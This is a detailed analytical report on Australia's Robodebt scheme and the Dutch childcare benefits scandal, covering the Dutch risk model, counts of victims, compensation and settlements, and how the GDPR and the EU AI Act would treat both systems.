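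The figure of 26,000 wronged families can be confused with the roughly 26,000 childcare applications the model selected, but these were mostly different people. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, the organisation that compensates victims of the scandal had recognised about 5,500, or roughly 7 per cent, as victims by January 2024. If 26,000 families were wronged, the model had selected at most about one in five of them at some point.

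Even this probably overstates the model's part. The 5,500 include people it selected only for a check of their rent benefit, and people the tax authority wronged in a different year for a different reason. But the count excludes anyone who suffered because officials used the scores for other purposes. The screening team, which helped start investigations of suspected fraud by childcare organisations, added the scores to its assessments. Officials also used them to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and kept using old scores for this until July 2020, after the monthly runs had ended.

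The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tried to trace this wider use in 2023. It found three preliminary screenings in which officials had used the scores in deciding to pursue a fraud case, but could not fully establish how widely staff had shared the scores. The committee of inquiry that reported to the Dutch House of Representatives in 2024 concluded that sharing unsubstantiated scores and unlawfully processed data had worsened the consequences for people.

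The investigations led by the CAF team, the anti-fraud unit behind the Dadim case, mostly reached parents through their childcare provider. *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), by the compensation organisation Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, divides these investigations into two phases. Officials first investigated a childcare organisation or childminding agency, then assessed the entitlement of the parents who used it. A parent without a high risk score could therefore come under suspicion for using a provider that was being investigated.

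The 2024 study of 2,400 files addresses the narrower question of whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. It found no sign that they did. Officials telephoned parents or organisations in 140 of the 1,200 files the model had selected and in 83 of the other 1,200. In the childcare cases, they also sent more reminders to people the model had selected than to the comparison group, where only 14 of the 197 people who had not fully replied got one. The one notable difference to the disadvantage of people the model had selected was that officials more often marked them for special handling in future, although this seldom led to another check.

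The study's comparison group for the rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The childcare comparison group consisted of people whom the tax authority also regarded as high-risk, because they received large benefits. The researchers did not judge whether the model should have selected anyone, or whether officials had decided the cases correctly.

The selection could still do harm even if officials were equally harsh with everyone selected. Someone's chance of losing benefit through the model was the chance of being selected multiplied by the chance that the official then cut the benefit. If officials cut benefits equally often for the Dutch and foreign nationals they reviewed, a sixfold difference in the chance of selection would produce a sixfold difference in the chance of losing benefit. The study does not break down the outcomes by nationality, so the true difference could be larger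 or smaller.

If the tax authority had kept the model but recovered money proportionally, poor and foreign parents would still have faced more checks, which would still have been discriminatory, but a missing €500 would have led to a debt of about €417. If it had kept all-or-nothing recovery and chosen files at random, the burden would have fallen more evenly, but a different family would have owed €10,000. In either case, the CAF investigations could have gone ahead much as they did. The algorithm therefore explains much about who bore the risk of a check, but little about the size of the debts or the group stops.

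### Do officials defer to an algorithm?

Officials may also have trusted the score too much. Following a computer's advice despite warning signs from other sources is called automation bias. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants assessed teachers and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

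The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no automation bias. This time the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

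In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the publicity had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparable group from before the scandal.

These null results show no extra deference to an algorithm over a human expert, but people may still defer too much to both. The results also come from asking people in a survey to judge a fictional teacher, so they may not hold for officials working through a pile of files under a manager's deadline.

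Interviews with officials who use such tools suggest something similar. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* found that officials most often combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. But people may not notice when they defer, or may not want to admit it to an interviewer.

In 30 to 40 per cent of the model's selections, Dutch officials neither reduced nor stopped the benefit, and in some cases they raised it, so the records do not suggest that they approved every suspicion automatically. Selective adherence, in which officials follow a model more readily when it matches their stereotypes, is harder to rule out, since they could see an applicant's nationality. Researchers found no trace of nationality in the 2,400 files they examined, but a prejudiced official would be unlikely to have written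 it down.

The harm could occur even when officials did not defer to the score. An official could have ignored it, read the file carefully, found a small gap in the payments and still set the benefit at zero, because all-or-nothing recovery required it. The experiments measure whether people use their own judgement when they are free to do so. Dutch officials could decide whether a document was missing, but they had little say over the consequences.

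### What the reviewer could change

The officials who reviewed the model's selections had part of what human review requires. They could ask for evidence and had the authority to approve an application. This protected parents whose papers were complete, and probably some others whom an official phoned. Automatically refusing everyone who scored above 0.8 would have been much worse.

But the officials reviewed applications one at a time, and the model's faults were visible only across many of them. An official might have noticed that most of the files on their desk came from single parents with low incomes, but could not tell whether such parents made more mistakes or the model picked them more often. The official also could not see the indicators or remove one. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* later recommended regular contact between a model's developers and the people who handle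 its selections, as well as random samples and control groups.

The tax authority could have cheaply added 100 randomly chosen childcare applications to the 300 or so that officials already checked each month. It could then have compared how often each group contained errors, and learned how many ordinary Dutch couples had a missing signature or an unpaid part of the bill. Such gaps were common, so the results might have embarrassed the people who treated them as signs of fraud. But only managers or ministers could have ordered the sample, and someone would have needed the authority to change the recovery rule in response.

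## Who was harmed, how badly, and what repair has cost

The most reliable counts of the people harmed come from later lawsuits and compensation schemes. Australia's figures are based on the debts its government raised, while the Dutch figures are based on parents who applied for compensation, so a larger total does not mean that a programme did more harm.

| Country | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
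| Australia | About 1.15 million | Reviews in the online phases, including those that found no debt |
| | About 433,000 | People against whom the government unlawfully asserted a debt |
| | About 381,000 | People from whom it recovered money |
| | About 125,000 | People who registered for the 2026 settlement |
| Netherlands | 69,577 | Parents who applied for compensation |
| | 43,753 | Parents the government recognised as victims |
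| | 122,715 | Children known to the compensation organisation |

### Counting the people

Robodebt's reviews far outnumber its debtors because many reviews found no debt and one person could have several reviews. The appropriate figure for people with unlawful debts is 433,000, which the Federal Court of Australia relied on when approving the 2021 settlement and Beach used again in 2026. The Commonwealth asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million, or 43 per cent. About 52,000 people faced a demand but paid nothing.

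Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. For one group in the 2026 settlement, the department later recalculated the averaged debts from other evidence and arrived at a sum at least as large as the one it had already taken. Their original debts were still unlawful. The 433,000 figure excludes people who answered the letter with their own income details and received a debt based on those, as well as people who had to search for old payslips and turned out to owe nothing.

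Dutch parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. The state secretary now in charge is Sandra Palmen, who had called for compensation as an official in the 2017 memo. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), her progress report to parliament, gives the position at the end of 2025. The compensation organisation gave each application a quick first check and then, unless the parent declined, a fuller assessment that included the parent's own account. It recognised 63 per cent of the applicants whose cases it had completed. A third of the parents it recognised had failed the first check. The children in the table include foster children and the children of parents' partners and former partners, so some may not have lived in a household that faced a demand.

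The total for parents may be too high. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC spoke to seven people closely involved in the assessments and reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If so, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The dispute is largely about letters between the tax authority and parents. One ground for recognition was that the tax authority had stopped a parent's benefit without assessing the case individually. This could apply when the tax authority said a parent had never replied but could not prove that it had written to them. The ministry has a database of outgoing and incoming mail that it now considers reliable, but did not use the database in the assessments.

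In a July 2026 letter, Palmen, writing as State Secretary for Finance, called the NRC report incorrect and incomplete. The database records that a standard letter was sent, but not whether or how the parent answered, and a parent could be a victim on several grounds. Settling the matter would require repeating every assessment, which Palmen refused to do because it would cause unrest and delay. That is a fair objection to striking individual parents off the list, but it does not show that the total is right, so 43,753 is better read as the number of parents the government recognised as victims than as the number it wronged.

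The total also leaves out anyone who never applied or who gave up. After failing the first check, 5,286 applicants declined the fuller assessment. The organisation eventually recognised about four in ten of those who persisted, so some of the 5,286 were probably victims too.

### Were the debts "individually modest"?

The court's figures give two Australian averages:

- Asserted: A$1.763 billion ÷ 433,000 people = about A$4,070 each
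- Recovered: A$751 million ÷ 381,000 people = about A$1,970 each

Many Robodebts were modest for someone with a steady salary, and some former recipients may have had one by the time the letters came. But a debt of A$4,070 would take more than three years to repay at A$50 a fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia observed that many people could hardly afford to repay, and that many were badly placed to understand or challenge the debt.

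In the Netherlands, the errors tended to be modest, but all-or-nothing recovery could turn them into large debts. Not every demand was large, however. A ministerial letter of March 2026, republished by the parliamentary documents website 1848.nl, discusses parents with relatively low repayments, below €2,000 a year in one or two years.

### How similar debts did unequal damage

Suppose two people each receive a demand for A$4,000. One pays it from savings. The other uses the rent money, falls into arrears and loses their flat. Years later the government refunds both payments. The refund covers most of the first person's loss but only a small part of the second's.

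Dutch compensation records indicate how often families had other debts as well. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of Palmen's answers to the lower house of parliament, reports that the compensation scheme had paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each. Public bodies had written off another €1.06 billion. Some of these debts would have existed anyway, but a family that has lost its childcare benefit and must repay several years of it will often have to leave other bills unpaid. Another 242 parents used an emergency procedure to prevent an eviction or the seizure of their property. Because the procedure is part of the compensation scheme, these parents were still at risk of these losses after the government had admitted fault.

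Parents who lost the benefit had to pay the full price of childcare, find a cheaper arrangement or work less, and those who worked less had less money to repay the debt. The Dutch State Secretary for Finance lists five kinds of loss that may exceed the scheme's standard amounts: medical costs, lost income, the sale or loss of a home or other property, business losses, and the extra cost of replacement childcare. Parents who settled such claims through Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, received a further €76,000 on average, based on roughly 1,700 parents. These parents probably had heavier losses than most, and the consequences may well have cost them more than the original debt.

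The harm also depended on how officials collected a debt. Dutch parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get a payment plan they could afford. Illness could make the harm far greater than the debt itself. Australia's 2026 settlement allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, about 12 times the average Robodebt.

Former partners of Dutch victims can receive a flat €10,000, and 5,261 had done so by the end of 2025. They had shared a benefit claim with a victim and later separated, so this figure does not measure how many relationships the debts ended. The Dutch government also supports about 1,700 affected parents abroad, half of them in Belgium. It pays for those who want to return and had helped 185 parents or families do so by the end of 2025, but it does not record how many had left because of their debts.

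Some parents also took complaints of racial discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Palmen reports that the institute had ruled on 31 of them, finding indirect discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. These parents had chosen to complain, so the proportions may not hold for other parents.

### Deaths and children removed from their families

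Beach refers to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, which is a weaker claim than saying the debts caused the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a debt demand that arrives shortly before a death is evidence of a link but doesn't show how much the demand contributed.

The 2026 settlement covers people who were close to someone who died, if the Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. The debt does not have to be the only cause. The settlement's administrator will assess each claim, and these assessments could eventually produce a count of deaths judged by a common standard. That count would be a minimum, because it would leave out anyone whose relatives did not register or did not become ill.

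The Dutch scheme for bereaved relatives covers 541 applicants who have died. That figure includes deaths from any cause, so it is not a death toll. Among nearly 70,000 adults, several hundred would probably have died over these years even without the scandal.

Child protection authorities also removed children from some of the affected families. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter of September 2026, describes an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful repayment demands. A debt could contribute to a removal, for example by causing the family to lose its home or putting the parents under severe strain, but a removal that followed a debt was not necessarily caused by it. Many affected parents were single and poor, and such families may come to the attention of child protection services more often even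 without a benefit debt. To estimate the effect of the debts, researchers would have to compare the affected families with similar families who had kept their benefit, and to find out what happened to a particular child, they would have to read the file.

EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised reassessment of the file of every child removed from their family is not going ahead for the time being, which has angered parents and children. One couple told the programme that their daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. Without a reassessment, many other families may never learn whether the debt played a part in the decision to take their children.

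### Two settlements in Australia

The Australian government began by refunding the money it had collected. The class action, which began in November 2019, sought more than refunds. Its first settlement, of A$112 million in 2021, went to people who had repaid some of a debt calculated by income averaging. Shared equally among the 381,000, it would have come to less than A$300 each before legal costs.

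At that stage the claimants had little evidence of what officials had known. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought ministers and senior officials should have realised that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. In September 2024 two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that the class action could add a claim for misfeasance in public office. To win such a claim, people must prove four things:

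- An official did something beyond their legal power.
- The official did it while purporting to carry out public duties.
- The official knew it was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to that, and intended harm, knew that harm was likely or recklessly disregarded the risk.
- It did cause harm.

The claim concerned five senior officials in the two departments. The parties reached an agreement after mediation in July 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. There was no trial, so no court has decided whether any official committed the tort.

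Under the new settlement, the Commonwealth pays up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the settlement scheme and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| The Commonwealth took money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or took more than a later recalculation supported | A$1,750, without evidence of loss |
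| The Commonwealth took nothing, or took no more than a later recalculation supported | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |
| The debt was based on income details the person supplied in reply to the letter | None, and no individual assessment |
| A person close to the claimant died | None, but can ask for an individual assessment |

In an individual assessment, people can claim further economic loss, up to A$20,000 for other harm resulting from that loss, such as distress, and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. They can also claim aggravated damages, which have no cap. The administrator may ask them for documents or an interview. People who cannot prove their losses can instead take the fixed payment, which is quicker. This option is sensible, but some of those who suffered most may end up with A$1,750 because they lost their records when they fell ill or moved house.

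The compensation fund also has to pay A$35 million to the company that financed the litigation. That would leave about A$440 million, or roughly A$3,500 for each of the 125,000 people who registered. Actual payments will vary widely, and some of those people will not qualify. The court expects the money to cover individual claims almost in full, and anything left over goes back to the Commonwealth.

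Even if everyone who registered had a Robodebt, they would make up less than 30% of the 433,000. Some of the others may not have heard about the settlement, or may have thought the fixed payment was not worth the trouble. Beach let some people register late and reinstated 531 who had opted out of the class action.

The administrator expects to make all the fixed payments by February 2027 and to pay the individual claims by the end of July 2028, so someone who got one of the first online letters could wait 12 years for full compensation. The scheme will have cost the government up to about A$1.4 billion, including refunds of the A$751 million it had collected. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt.

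### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch call their compensation effort the recovery operation (*hersteloperatie*). Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The standard damages are 25 per cent of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year the problem lasted. For a €10,000 debt that remained unresolved for ten years, the damages would be €12,500 (€2,500 plus €10,000). Adding the original €10,000 would bring the total to €22,500, so the parent would receive the €30,000 minimum.

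About 60 per cent of the parents received exactly the minimum, while 1,864 received more than €90,000. The high minimum made it less important to calculate small losses precisely, but it also made recognition very valuable. If NRC is right about the 20,000 parents, the government paid them at least €600 million by mistake.

The table shows some of the main payments as of the latest dates reported by Palmen and the Tweede Kamer, which range from the end of 2025 to March 2026.

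| Payment | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic compensation | About 43,700 parents | €40,418 on average |
| Extra damages through SGH | About 1,700 parents | €76,000 on average |
| Private debts paid off | 15,502 parents | €13,921 on average |
| Children's payment | 115,368 children | Up to €10,000 |
| Former partners' payment | 5,261 people | €10,000 |

By the end of 2025 the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, or roughly €158,000 per recognised parent. Only a quarter of this was basic compensation. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total, and in March 2026 it expected to need no more than €11.6 billion.

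Repair has been expensive partly because it gives parents the individual attention they had not received before. Each parent in the fuller assessment had a personal case handler, who wrote down the parent's story and reviewed what had happened in each year. The organisation completed about 60,000 of these assessments, finishing at the end of 2025. In January 2025 it employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff.

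The repair was also very slow. Courts had ordered the organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79 per cent. It had to pay penalties for lateness, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these were no longer an effective incentive. The State Secretary for Finance conceded that the system for additional damages could not handle so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. The organisation had also made errors in its own decisions, and it upheld, at least in part, 37 per cent of the objections on which it had formally decided.

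More than 20,000 parents had claimed additional damages by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 claims. The committee that originally assessed them would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government directed parents to two quicker routes that use standard amounts. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation that works out what they should receive, or enter their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website that opened in December 2025.

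Four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long to make an offer, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). After their experience with the tax authority, many may prefer talking to someone over filling in another government form. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month, but needed to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, it would complete about 4,500 of the roughly 10,000 claims required by then. Parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up a claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government has set up a taskforce to speed up the work. A bill from October would set out the steps, deadlines and support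 for parents more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They must then show how much they lost and make a plausible case that the benefit problems caused it. Without this requirement, the government would pay for unrelated misfortunes. But parents must again produce evidence about events of ten or more years ago, and the burden of proof is heaviest for those with the largest losses.

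### What money could not reverse

Beach wrote in the opening paragraph of the 2026 judgment that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering Robodebt had caused. Some of the harm was lost time. A four-year-old whose parents lost their childcare benefit in the Dadim case in 2014 was about 16 by 2026. Compensation could pay off the family's debts but not change the conditions in which the child had grown up.

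Some children carried the financial harm into adulthood because they took out student loans after their parents lost income. The recovery operation compensates the parents for that income and lets them decide whether to help with the loan. The children's own payment is meant as a helping hand and depends on their age, not on what each child lost. When MPs asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, Palmen said that no number could be given.

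The courts may yet require the government to do more for the children. In a case brought by the children of an affected parent, the Hague district court held the State liable for the harm they had suffered. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the judgment on 3 December, the week after it was published. If other courts follow the judgment, many more of the 122,715 children could seek damages in their own right.

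## How European data protection and AI law would treat the two systems

The Dutch children's claims concern past harm, but European law also has rules meant to prevent such harm, mainly in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Neither applies to Australian benefit agencies, so the question for Robodebt is whether they would have covered the scheme if an EU member state had run it. Both apply in the Netherlands, but most of the harm there occurred before they took effect.

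| Rule | Applies from | What it could have covered in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 data protection directive, through a Dutch act | 2001 | The risk model's first five years and the 2014 decision to stop the Dadim parents' benefits |
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 35 | 25 May 2018 | About 18 of the model's 80 monthly runs |
| AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Nothing |

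The 1995 directive already restricted decisions made by software alone, but only if the software evaluated something about the person, such as creditworthiness or reliability. It did not require the impact assessments that the GDPR later introduced.

### Article 22 and Robodebt's debts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

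Robodebt's online phase meets each part of the definition:

- **A decision.** The software worked out that someone owed a certain sum and sent a notice demanding it.
- **Solely automated.** The Royal Commission found no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying these debts. Recipients did enter figures or click to confirm them, but they were the people the decision was about, and had no say in how the department used the answers.
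- **Legal effects.** The department treated the notice as establishing a debt, and could then withhold benefits or take a tax refund. Article 22 has no minimum amount, so it makes no difference that the average debt was only about A$4,070.

The manual phase of 2015 is harder to classify, because staff applied the averaging rule themselves. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that human review counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, many of the manual debts might also count as automated if software did the calculation and the officer only passed it on.

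Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Robodebt involved no contract, and confirming a yearly income figure was not consent to a decision by software. But the third exception is broad. A parliament that wanted a scheme like Robodebt could probably authorise the automation in a short clause, as long as it added safeguards.

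The Netherlands has used this exception broadly. Its act implementing the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, unless they are based on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The act requires suitable safeguards but specifies a right to human intervention only for organisations that are not public authorities. For a public authority, the ordinary right to object may be enough. The Dadim parents had that right, but officials left their objections unanswered for up to two years.

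A scheme like Robodebt in the Netherlands might therefore have been allowed under Article 22 of the GDPR as the mechanical application of a rule. The best counterargument is that averaging was profiling, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation, and Robodebt estimated what people had earned in fortnights for which it had no figures. A court might not accept this, since the calculation was only simple division.

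Article 5 of the GDPR, a less famous provision, fits the fault better because it requires personal data to be accurate. If someone earned nothing in a fortnight and the department recorded A$500, the record was wrong whether software or an officer had made the entry, so the rule would have covered the manual phase too. It applies regardless of how many people the error affected or how much each of them lost.

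### When a score counts as the decision

The Dutch risk model raises a different problem, because officials formally decided what happened to the applications it selected. The most relevant ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely OQ was to repay. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

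The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a "determining role" in granting credit, according to the court's press release. The German court that referred the case believed they did. The CJEU judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22. The court's interpretation applies to the article from 2018 onward, so in principle it also covers the Dutch model's last 18 months.

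Whether the ruling covers the Dutch scores depends on the decision in question. The decision to reduce or stop a benefit probably falls outside it. Officials often did neither, and when they did cut a benefit, they relied on missing documents or payments rather than the score. They may still have given the scores too much weight, but that would not mean the scores determined the decision.

The case for applying it to the selection is stronger, since selection left new applicants without any benefit until an official had reviewed their papers. In the earlier example, the parents' own share of the childcare bill would have risen from about €167 to €1,000 a month while they waited. This is surely a significant effect for a parent on the low income typical of those selected, and no official had chosen to impose it.

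The tax authority could reply that any benefits agency has to choose which claims to check, and that waiting for a check is not a decision about entitlement. That argument is reasonable if the check takes two days, but much less so if it takes months. For most parents who had only reported a change, the selection would probably not count, because their payments continued.

The clearest Dutch match for Article 22 is the program that automatically refused to settle debts above an upper limit, not the risk model. A refusal could keep a family in debt for years. Officials applied the all-or-nothing recovery rule themselves, and Article 22 does not restrict harsh decisions made by people.

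### The unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

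The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, largely agreed with that objection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change of structure. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the wording about a right. Under the drafts, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter to banks and insurers but hardly to benefit claimants.

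None of this is law yet, so in early December 2026 Article 22 still has its original wording. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament to have one in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

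### Where European law counts people

The number of people a programme reaches matters under Article 35 of the GDPR, but not under Article 22. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation must describe the planned processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them.

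Article 35 always requires an assessment for large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or criminal convictions, and for large-scale monitoring of public places. Neither category fits the two scandals well, because income records are not on the list of sensitive data and nationality is not the same as ethnic origin.

An organisation must also carry out an assessment if it evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the results. This closely describes the Dutch model. The duty is wider than Article 22 because the decisions need not be based solely on automated processing, so it still applies when an official is added at the end of the process.

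For other cases, the EU's data protection authorities published a list of nine warning signs in 2017, and advised that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Large scale is one of them. The authorities set no number, but suggest considering how many people are affected, in absolute terms or as a share of the relevant population, along with the amount of data, the duration and the geographical area. Robodebt would have had at least four of the signs:

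- automated decisions with legal effects
- data on a large scale
- matching of separate datasets, from the tax office and the benefits agency
- people in a vulnerable position

The scheme would probably have needed an assessment even if it had reached only a few thousand people, because three of the four signs do not depend on scale. So under European law, a large number of people strengthens the case for an assessment but is rarely decisive.

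A data protection impact assessment might have helped, because officials planning Robodebt would have had to put the method and its risks in one document, and the department already knew that about 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated ones. But the department would have been assessing its own plan, and the officials who ticked a checklist to confirm that no legislation was required might have completed the assessment in the same way. An agency has to consult the data protection authority beforehand only if it concludes that the risk will remain high despite its precautions.

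The Dutch tax authority did write a privacy assessment. Its explanation of why the model used the age of the citizen service number should have prompted questions about discrimination, but no one acted on the warning.

The Digital Omnibus would also change Article 35. The May draft would replace the national lists of processing that requires an assessment with a single EU-wide list, and introduce a common template and method. Whoever draws up the list would have to consider the "scope" of the processing, among other things. The list would be an obvious place to name benefit recovery programmes above a certain size, although the draft sets no size threshold.

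The AI Act considers the number of people affected at a different stage, when the Commission decides under Article 7 whether to add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Most of the Act's duties apply to uses on that list. The Commission must weigh, among other criteria, how widely the system is or will be used, how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group. It must also consider how dependent people are on the result, whether they are vulnerable, and how easy the outcome is to reverse.

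These criteria would fit both scandals, but they guide decisions about whole categories of systems. Once a use is on the list, a municipality with 200 claimants has broadly the same duties as a national agency with 400,000, and an agency that expands its programme tenfold does not cross a new legal threshold.

### Would Robodebt count as AI?

Robodebt would almost certainly not count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules that people have written, and people wrote all the rules that mattered in Robodebt.

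The Dutch model, by contrast, would very probably be an AI system because the points in its final scorecard came from training, even though a clerk could have added them up on paper.

Somewhat oddly, the Act would cover a model that selected about 26,000 childcare applications for a human check, but not software that raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people without such a check. One reason to draw the line here is that a trained model can pick up patterns its makers did not intend, whereas anyone with access to Robodebt's rules could read them. But the rules were of little use to recipients who never saw them, and a fixed rule can repeat an error as widely as a trained model can. The Commission also could not use Article 7 to bring Robodebt under the Act, because that article covers only AI systems.

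If Robodebt had counted as AI, it would clearly have been high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

The tax authority might argue that its model did none of these things and merely chose which files to check. The Act exempts some systems on the list that only do preparatory work or do not materially influence a decision. But systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and the risk model profiled people. The tax authority would therefore have to argue that choosing files for a check is not part of evaluating eligibility, which is difficult when the check is about eligibility. The Commission issued draft guidelines on such classification questions in 2026, according to the law firm Paul,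 Weiss.

### The duties that begin in December 2027

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The delay covers most of the obligations in the chapter on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That chapter includes the rules on human oversight and on assessing effects on fundamental rights. An authority that introduced a model like the Dutch one today would not yet have to comply with those rules.

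Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or override it. The authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

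The Dutch officials could disregard a score but could not interpret it, so the tax authority would have had to show them which indicators had raised it. Because the authority had developed the model as well as used it, it would also have had to examine its training data for bias, which might have exposed the nationality indicator earlier.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs. It does not have to estimate how many people are in the affected groups. The body must then notify a supervisory authority of the results.

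This assessment could have covered more than the model itself. To answer the question about harm honestly, an assessor would have had to mention all-or-nothing recovery, which a check of only the scores' accuracy would miss.

### What a nominal reviewer would change

An agency running Robodebt in the EU might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by telling staff to approve every debt. At one minute per case, 20,000 notices a week would take about 333 hours, or nine full-time staff, but an officer cannot get payslips from an employer in one minute.

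The nine people should make no legal difference. Under the authorities' guidelines, token involvement does not count, and the SCHUFA judgment supports treating the software's result as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. But someone would have to prove that the reviewers were nominal. A recipient sees only their own letter, and would need records held by the agency showing how many cases each officer handled and how often they changed anything.

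| Safeguard | Robodebt's online phase | Dutch risk model | Could a nominal reviewer avoid it? | Does it examine the whole programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR ban on solely automated decisions | Yes, unless national law authorised them | Perhaps, for selections that held up payment | Not lawfully, but often in practice | No |
| GDPR accuracy rule | Yes | Yes, for the data it used | No | No, but a breach can reveal a shared error |
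| GDPR impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Act human oversight | No | Yes | Not lawfully, because reviewers need competence and authority | Partly, through the system's design |
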